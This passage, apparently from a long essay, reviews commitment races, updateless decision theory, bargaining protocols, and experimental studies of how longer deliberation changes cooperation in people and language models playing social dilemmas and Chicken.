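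In another problem, choosing early seems to help only for a while. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its occasional random experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would yield 0. The statement is therefore true if it is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove the statement itself. An agent that thinks for long enough therefore proves that crossing yields 0 and stays put, while one that hasn't found the proof may go on crossing and getting 10. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the proof. This argument is only a sketch, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned it in a comment.

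In another comment on the timing problem, Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which an even earlier state of the inductor decides how to use the state that chooses the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection from harmful knowledge but also leave more to a very early state that may choose badly. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, which is too late, or was lucky in its starting beliefs. In the same discussion, abramdemski preferred to rely on human intuitions about what an agent should ignore, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An agent that ignores too much might give up control to beings that don't exist, and one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate.

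## How long to think before committing: the problem of commitment races

An agent facing Drescher's predictor does best to choose its policy before it works out the prediction. When two agents can each bind themselves, both may want to do so before learning what the other has done, and an agent that thinks less can commit sooner. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, called this a commitment race. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone arranged those consequences to put pressure on them:

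1. Such an agent gives way to a commitment it has learned of if resisting would leave it worse off.
2. Others can therefore gain by binding themselves, provided the agent learns of it before choosing.
3. The agent can gain in the same way, but only if it binds itself before it learns of a commitment that would make it give way.
4. So each agent wants to commit early, before it has thought much about the others or about anything else.
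5. Agents that commit in ignorance of one another may make incompatible commitments, and then none of them can back down.

Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they give in to others' commitments, and bullies because they exploit anyone who gives in to theirs. He grants that concern for reputation usually protects people, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying and so has a reason to refuse. He expects this protection to be weaker among AIs, which could bind themselves by changing their own code, but he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

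"Early" here refers to logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about one another. This order can differ from clock time, because an agent that can predict the choice another will make tomorrow can respond to it today. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) explains that predicting another agent puts the predictor later in logical time. In Chicken, however, it can be better to be earlier.

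### When both drivers can refuse to think

Earlier, only driver A could refuse to think. Now suppose both drivers can. A driver who commits goes straight without trying to predict the other. A driver who thinks will swerve on discovering that the other has committed. If both think, they play the mixed equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

| | B thinks | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A thinks** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
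| **A commits** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, with thinking in place of swerving. It has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other thinks, but two similar drivers have no obvious way to settle which of them will be which. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability c, and committing and thinking are worth the same:

4(1 − c) = 1 × c + 2(1 − c)

This gives c = 2/3 and an expected payoff of 4/3, less than the 2 each driver would get if both thought. In four meetings out of nine, both commit and crash. The population of hawks and thinkers settled at the same proportions for the same reason.

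Drivers rush to commit less often if thinkers do better against each other. If two thinkers let a shared coin toss decide who swerves, each gets an average payoff of 2.5. The probability of committing then falls to 0.6, and the expected payoff rises to 1.6.

### What a hasty agent gets wrong

An agent that commits early may not understand what it is committing to, but the table treats every commitment as equally well chosen. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up at war when they meet years later.

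The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of the most each could hope for. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they claim about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

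Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't commit herself to carrying out the threat.

Expecting such mistakes should make agents more cautious. Suppose that committing hastily lowers a driver's payoff by k on average, whatever the other driver does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver then commits with probability (2 − k)/3 and expects a payoff of (4 + k)/3. If k is 0.5, they commit half the time and expect 1.5, which is more than they would expect if hasty commitments never led to mistakes. They stop racing only if k is at least 2.

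But a driver who hasn't thought yet may not know how large k is. If k is 0.5 but both drivers ignore it and keep committing two-thirds of the time, their average payoff is only 1.

### Reasons to keep thinking

An agent might avoid the dilemma by thinking for as long as it likes about everything except the other agents. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues on these grounds that the time pressure is illusory ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). An agent's real deadline is the moment when it simulates another agent and reads that agent's commitment, and until then it can work carefully on its own. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar precaution for AIs.

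It is hard to think about a game without thinking about the other players. Martín Soto points out that even looking at the basic incentives reveals something about what an opponent will do. A 2025 post endorses this worry, but then describes what may be a fatal flaw in the argument. An agent that commits before looking could include an exception under which it gives way to anyone who issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This seems safe because the exception can't encourage ultimatums from people who don't know about it, but if agents adopt it, those who blindly issue ultimatums win after all.

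Similar agents also have a reason not to race, because their choices are correlated. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, recalls from a 2009 discussion that an agent can't always gain by using less computing power, because its opponents may decide to do the same. Two copies of one program will either both commit and get 0, or both think and get 2. Even if the correlation is imperfect, committing is worth no more to A than thinking when there is at least an even chance that the other driver's choice will mirror A's, whatever the other driver does in the remaining cases.

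This argument works only for agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the other agent's choice, and causal decision theory doesn't allow that. It also gives no protection against an opponent with a different design. Dai thinks it would be very difficult to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think.

Agents can also remove the incentive to commit first by refusing to be exploited. In an example from Yudkowsky, two players divide $10, and one demands $6 while the other considers $5 fair. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than a fair split would earn.

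In the drivers' game, a thinker who discovers that the other driver has committed could go straight slightly more than half the time. Against such a thinker, committing earns just under 2, while thinking earns 2. Against a driver who has committed, committing earns 0, while thinking earns nearly 0.5. Thinking is therefore better whatever the other driver does, so both think and get 2.

This reply rejects Kokotajlo's first premise. A thinker who learns of a commitment could get a payoff of 1 by swerving, but accepts an average of about 0.5 instead to make the commitment unprofitable. Kokotajlo agrees that a rational agent would probably do something like this, but isn't confident that people will build AIs that way. Dai is less sure that the problem has a good solution even in theory, because nobody has managed to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

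Refusal also deters only opponents who take it into account. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the danger in 1984 with two people on an island. One always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to force the other to work. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats and can't hide it. But one day the bomber forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, the bomber carries it out, and both die. Opponents who committed before learning of the refusal, or who sincerely believe that $6 is fair, would be just as dangerous.

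### Updateless agents

An updateless agent seems well placed to avoid the race. It can learn that its opponent has committed and still go straight, if that was part of the policy it judged best beforehand. Yudkowsky therefore argues that such an agent never needs to avoid information.

Soto accepts this but denies that it solves the problem. The agent still has to decide, from its starting beliefs, which later discoveries its actions should depend on. If it swerves whenever it learns that the other driver is going straight, it can be exploited, but if it goes straight regardless, it risks a crash. Like refusing to think, going straight regardless looks best to an agent that sees less than a 75% chance of meeting a driver who can't be influenced. Two updateless agents with such beliefs will crash, even if each already knows exactly what the other will do.

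Updatelessness moves the race back to the agents' starting beliefs. Some beliefs would lead them to coordinate, and Soto has no proof that such beliefs are rare. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. An agent that improves at Go doesn't find it easier to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with equally capable agents may be similar.

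*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes making early commitments less dangerous by letting an agent revise them when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. Suppose that in Chicken, B predicts A's policy perfectly and moves first, and A sees B's move before choosing. A assumes that B will base its move on the prediction, so A's best policy is to go straight whatever B does. Then B goes straight, and it occurs to A for the first time that some drivers do this regardless of what they predict.

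A "closed-minded" agent would keep to its policy and crash. An open-minded one estimates what probability it should have given to such drivers if it had thought of them at the start. If that probability is 80%, going straight regardless would have been worth 0.8 on average and giving way 1, so A swerves. If it is 50%, A still goes straight.

An ordinary driver who foresees that A will settle on 80% can exploit this by going straight to make A think of the other kind of driver. A then gets 1 from this driver instead of 4. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, A accepts the loss because it would have chosen to give way if it had known of both kinds of driver from the beginning. An agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its fuller beliefs and also avoid this kind of exploitation.

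Kokotajlo objects that agents could now race to behave strangely, so that others revise their beliefs and give in. The proposal does remove one reason for haste, because agents are no longer bound by the beliefs they held when they committed. But it assumes that they have a sound way of assigning probabilities to ideas that are new to them. It also sets aside uncertainty about the results of calculations, which is central to races in logical time.

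### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Some proposals aim to make incompatible commitments less harmful. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, the successors will together demand 120%.

The 2025 post on commitment races proposes graded penalties for this situation. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of that demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. Two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds would leave both with nothing. Under these penalties a small misjudgement causes only a small loss, but they do little for agents whose ideas of fairness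 differ widely.

Agents could instead make their commitments conditional. An agent might promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise. This works if each can verify the other's promise, but two agents that hastily choose different conditions may meet neither.

DiGiovanni prefers safe Pareto improvements, which don't require agents to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could make the same demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

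Suppose two committed drivers can stop just before they crash and get 1 each, the same as if they had given way. If each still commits two-thirds of the time, their average payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.78. But committing is now less risky. If the other driver commits with probability c, committing is worth 4 − 3c and thinking is worth 2 − c, so committing is better unless c = 1, when the two are equal. If both drivers respond by always committing, they get 1 each, less than the 1.33 they averaged when collisions were fatal.

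The improvement is therefore safe only if it doesn't lead agents to demand more. DiGiovanni discusses conditions meant to ensure this, such as requiring an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. To rely on such a condition, each side may have to verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose.

One kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an AI an extra goal for opponents to threaten instead of what it cares about. This arguably works only if the AI adopts the goal before any other bargaining commitment. If so, agents would have to make this safe commitment before a hasty one rules it out, which would move part of the commitment race earlier.

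### A delay before commitments bind

Filip Sondej's Boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a collision while they can still avoid it. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the order of publication. No commitment binds until a fixed delay has passed.

In Sondej's example, the delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or cancel it. Bob's deadline is later, so his decision may depend on Alice's, while hers can't depend on his. He decides to cancel his commitment if she keeps hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. She gets 4 and he gets 1, instead of 0 each.

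The decisions stay sealed so that nobody can make a threat credible before the deadline. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages drivers from revealing theirs. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, in case he thinks of a deal that is better for both.

Sondej's protocol allows one race at the beginning, to publish first, and aims to prevent any others. In the drivers' game, if each is equally likely to publish first and the later driver always gives way, two drivers who both commit average 2.5 each. Committing is then always better than thinking, so both race, but neither crashes and each gets more than the 2 they would get if both thought. Bob could still refuse to give way and hope that Alice backs down. Sondej considers this less likely when both know who was first and only Bob can make his decision conditional.

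The protocol's main weakness is that it works only if agents cannot bind themselves elsewhere. An agent that can alter its own code could bind itself before joining, and the race would then take place before the protocol applies. Sondej thinks the hardest part would be persuading those who run the shared system to adopt the rules, and suggests that participants might penalise commitments made outside it. The protocol also needs an agreed record of who committed first, which agents don't have if they only predict one another and never communicate.

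## What people and language models do when they can think longer before playing

Unlike most of the agents in these models, people rarely know what further thinking is worth, but they may still think harder when more is at stake. The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta developed a theory of this in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016) and tested it on students in Barcelona.

Their players reason in steps. Each step has a value, v(k), which depends on the payoffs, and a cost, c(k), which depends on how hard the player finds it. The rule is:

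take step k if v(k) ≥ c(k), and stop at the first step for which c(k) > v(k)

Like Russell and Wefald's, this rule looks only one step ahead.

In the experiments, two players each named a whole number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens. A player who named exactly one less than the other got 20 extra tokens, and players who named the same number each got 10 extra. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

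Alaoui and Penta then raised the larger bonus from 20 tokens to 80. This leaves every best reply unchanged, so the reasoning is no harder, but it can earn a player more. In one version of the theory, the value of a step of reasoning is the most that a player could gain by changing the planned move. With the 20-token bonus, a player planning to say 20 could gain at most 18 tokens, by saying 18 when the opponent says 19. With the 80-token bonus, the same change would gain 78.

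Students chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger, as the theory predicts. But the bonus rose for both players, so some students may have chosen lower numbers because they expected their opponents to think harder.

Students' choices also depended on their opponents. Alaoui and Penta divided the students by subject in some sessions and by test score in others, and told them which group their opponent came from. Students in the more sophisticated groups chose lower numbers against each other than against the other group. This was sensible, because reasoning all the way to 11 earns only 11 tokens against someone who stops at 19, while choosing 18 earns 38. In this game, the ability to reason deeply doesn't lower a player's payoff if the player can also judge where the opponent will stop.

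### Being seen to check

In the number game, nobody sees how long the other player thinks. In *Cooperate without looking*, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) studied the "envelope game", in which a similar choice is visible. In each round, a sealed envelope contains the amount that the first player could gain by defecting. That player chooses whether to look inside and then whether to cooperate. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

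Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per round to each player, and the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, so lasting cooperation is worth 10 on average. The temptation to defect is worth 2 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest. If one player defects, the other loses 10.

A player who never looks in the envelope should cooperate, because the average temptation is only 5.6, but one who looks will defect when it contains 20. A partner who stays with a player who looks would lose 1.2 in an average round, so the partner does better to leave.

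| What the first player does | What the partner does | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | Stays | 10.0 |
| Looks, and defects only when the temptation is 20 | Stays until a defection, suspecting nothing | 17.1 |
| Looks, and takes whatever is in the envelope | Sees this and leaves | 5.6 |

Looking in secret gains the first player 7.1, as we would expect from Good's theorem, but looking openly loses 4.4. If partners could never tell whether the first player had looked, the gain wouldn't last for long, because they would expect the first player to look and would leave anyway. The first player gets 10 only because the partner can see that the envelope is unopened.

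Opening an envelope is a form of observation, which differs from deliberation. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016) tested both. Participants decided whether to pay to help someone, and another participant then decided how much money to entrust to them. In one experiment, potential helpers could check the exact cost before they chose. In the other, the researchers measured how long they took to decide.

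In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when the other participant would learn how they had decided. Observers entrusted more money to people who helped without calculating than to those who calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers did return more of it. The second experiment matches deliberation more closely, but decision time is ambiguous, since a quick decision may mean that someone refuses to calculate or only that they find the choice easy.

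### When everyone can pay to deliberate

Thinking that no one observes can also make a whole population worse off. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016), Adam Bear and Rand modelled agents who sometimes play a prisoner's dilemma once and sometimes play it repeatedly. An agent can make the same intuitive move in both cases, or give up some of its payoff to work out which game it is in and choose accordingly. The amount it gives up varies at random from one encounter to the next.

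Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. In a repeated game, both get 3 if they cooperate and 0 if either defects. If 60% of games are repeated, a population that cooperates by intuition is stable. Deliberation helps an agent in this population only in the 40% of games played only once, where defecting raises its payoff by 1. The average gain from deliberating is therefore 0.4, so an agent should deliberate whenever the effort would lower its payoff by less than that.

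| Price of deliberation | How often agents defect in one-off games | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always too high | Never | 3.00 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, at random | 40% of the time | 2.44 |
| Free | Always | 1.80 |

Each agent gains by deliberating, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off as deliberation gets easier. They lose because their partners deliberate too, which is not why driver A loses in Chicken.

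Bear and Rand found that evolution in their model led either to agents who always defected and never deliberated, or to agents who cooperated by intuition and sometimes switched to defection after deliberating. It never favoured agents who defected by intuition and used deliberation to cooperate. Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant (2016) objected that such a model can't explain people who cooperate in one-off games even after thinking about it, as altruists do.

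Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen (2017) developed a more general model in which deliberation can also increase cooperation. Suppose we change the example so that only 20% of games are repeated. Deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 nine times out of ten, and by too much to be worthwhile the rest of the time. If agents can't deliberate, cooperation isn't stable, so everyone defects and gets 0. Deliberation lets agents who defect by intuition recognise a repeated game and cooperate, which raises the average payoff to about 0.40. The effect of deliberation therefore depends on which mistake agents make by intuition.

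The evidence about people is also mixed. Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people who decided faster gave more in a public goods game, where players can contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories and found almost no difference in giving between people who had to decide within ten seconds and people who had to wait.

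More recent models reduce a player's payoff for using conditional strategies. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) let players announce that they intend to cooperate, or stay silent, before they choose. The announcement is "cheap talk", meaning that it doesn't itself reduce the player's payoff or bind anyone. Players who announce and always cooperate, or stay silent and always defect, keep their full payoff. The other six strategies reduce it by a fixed amount. Players occupy a grid and tend to copy neighbours who do better.

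When the temptation to defect is strong, cooperation falls, recovers and then collapses as the price rises. It is fairly common at a price of 0.02. At about 0.1, enough players announce cooperation and then defect to suppress it. At 0.18 this deception is no longer worthwhile, and cooperation recovers. Above 0.25 it collapses because cooperating only with players who announce cooperation becomes too expensive.

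This pattern depends on what the modellers chose to charge for. A player who always announces cooperation and always defects pays the fee, although its behaviour never depends on what the other player does. Lying may well take effort, but if it were free, no fee would drive out liars and leave conditional cooperators. The pattern also depends on the grid, because defection mostly won whatever the fee when anyone could meet anyone. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, used the same fee and found that cooperation was highest when players switched to a random strategy in about one update in 1,000.

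### Language models that contribute less

Researchers can directly vary how much a language model reasons. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four players. A contributor therefore gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

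GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. Its contributions fell sharply with five or six steps of reasoning, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect. Because the model and the game stayed the same, this is better evidence about the effect of longer reasoning than a comparison between two models. But the steps also directed the content of the reasoning. In one five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which may have changed the model's goal as well as the amount of reasoning.

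The effect was much smaller in the same experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a built-in thinking mode. With thinking on, its contributions fell from 99% to 93%, and its cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 96%. When it could divide 100 points with a partner however it liked, the share it gave away fell from 41% to 32%.

Li and Shirado found larger gaps between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time, while o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, cooperated 16% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time and its "Thinking" counterpart 3%. The models in each pair differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so we can't tell how much of each gap reasoning caused.

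A player who cooperates less can earn more. In the one-off public goods game, when reasoning lowers GPT-4o's contributions from 96% to 33%, its own expected payoff rises by about 31 points and each other player's falls by the same amount. If all four players make the same change, each ends up 63 points worse off.

Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, whose cooperation declined over the rounds. GPT-4o was shown only the group's choices and its own earnings, so it was responding to what o1 did.

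### Whose payoff falls?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Punishing someone cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

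The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between GPT-4o and o1. The researchers also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort:

| o3-mini's effort | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
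| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

With more effort, the agents contributed more but earned less, probably because they punished one another more often relative to how often they rewarded one another. At high effort, they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed. This trend is weak evidence because the high-effort figures come from a single run and the difference between low and medium effort is small compared with the variation between runs.

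Contributions and payoffs can move in opposite directions for other reasons too. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), contributions rose from 48% to 71% when models could exchange one-word messages in a similar game, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. A study that reports only cooperation rates may therefore mislead readers about whether payoffs rose or fell.

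*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports payoffs for seven openly available models, with and without written reasoning, in four repeated games. Each model played against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. The table gives average payoffs in a trust game when players could see the last 80 rounds. Full cooperation yields 10, and almost no cooperation yields about 4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
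|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.00 | 5.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.38 | 4.76 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 5.37 | 4.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.00 | 10.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.81 | 8.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.38 | 6.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.07 | 6.32 |

Reasoning lowered the payoffs of three models, raised those of two and made little difference to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models cooperated in every round with or without reasoning, as long as they could see at least the previous round.

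A model that writes out its reasoning often lists past defections, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this causes the harm by making another defection easier to justify. Cooperation largely recovered when they replaced all but the last two remembered rounds with invented cooperative ones. But either both players reasoned or neither did, so the results can't show whether a lone reasoner would have gained at the other player's expense, as o1 did in the mixed groups.

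Reasoning can lower payoffs even when the players want exactly the same thing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, but they have never agreed on what it means. She can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob, which guarantees them a net 5 points.

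OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low effort and 0.9 at high effort. With more reasoning, it was more likely to conclude that the light had an obvious meaning that its partner would share. This is the misleading kind of computation, and here the mistaken belief is about another player. When the researchers gave both players the same written principles for coordinating, the score at high effort rose to 4.9.

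### Newer models

Stronger models tended to do the opposite in this game. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. xAI's Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%. Hayler and colleagues measured how often the models made this safe choice, not what they earned, though a partner who can see the animal has little reason to guess wrong.

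Other recent work suggests that reasoning makes cooperation more selective. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was in a prisoner's dilemma. At all four levels of reasoning effort, Gemini cooperated with similar partners and defected against dissimilar ones. As similarity fell, it shifted from cooperation to defection gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort. An agent would behave this way if it treated its own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice.

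In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models such as Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than conventional models did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was best for each player, while conventional models did not. This is again a comparison between models, but it counts against the idea that reasoning models avoid cooperating whatever the game.

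Training seems to affect how often a language model cooperates more than reasoning does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version cooperated 26.5% of the time.

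Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied groups of ten agents that could share information at no cost and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers automated the requests for information, so that agents only had to decide whether to share, both models did about equally badly, at 15% and 17%. A difference in willingness to help therefore doesn't explain the gap, and the gap alone doesn't show that o3's better reasoning was to blame.

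Models also differ in how they play a known last round. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated most of the time until round nine and never in round ten, much like the experienced participants in the experiments analysed by Embrey and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or wait. They fought in 65% of games of unknown length and in every game with a known length of ten rounds. Their written reasons included explicit backward induction.

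Models vary much less in bargaining. Affonso found that when different models negotiated, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total and were unrelated to how cooperative the models were elsewhere, so a model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily a tough negotiator. These figures compare whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning on a bargainer's share.

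Results from social dilemmas are also a poor guide to Chicken. For a model that cares only about its own payoff, further reasoning about a one-off prisoner's dilemma favours defecting, but in Chicken it could lead to either move. The closest test in these studies is a task from Hayler and colleagues in which two agents have to settle who goes through a narrow tunnel first. Models wrote programs to play both roles. The programs failed in about 7% of runs when one program controlled both agents, and in 17% when the two agents' programs came from different models. The researchers varied reasoning effort only in the cat-and-dog game, so they didn't test whether longer thinking would prevent these failures.

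### What the other player gets to see

None of these language-model studies lets a player see how much its opponent has thought or predict how much it will think. Guzman Piedrahita's agents saw one another's contributions, rewards and punishments but not their reasoning. Chupilkin's agents kept their reasoning private, and Liu's saw only past moves. The similarity signal comes closest, but it describes only how alike the players are.

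The studies can therefore detect reasoning that misleads a model or helps one player at the group's expense, but not a loss like driver A's in Chicken, which arose because B's programmer knew that A could compute.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of a model's reasoning on its payoff from the effect of its opponent knowing how much it can reason. The model would play Chicken with either a large or a small reasoning budget, and its opponent would either learn the size of that budget or not. If the opponent didn't know, any change in the model's payoff would come from the reasoning itself. If the opponent did know, and went straight more often against the model when it had the larger budget, the difference in the model's payoff between the two cases would measure how much it lost because its opponent expected it to think. Jordan and colleagues varied what observers could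 see in much this way, but with people.
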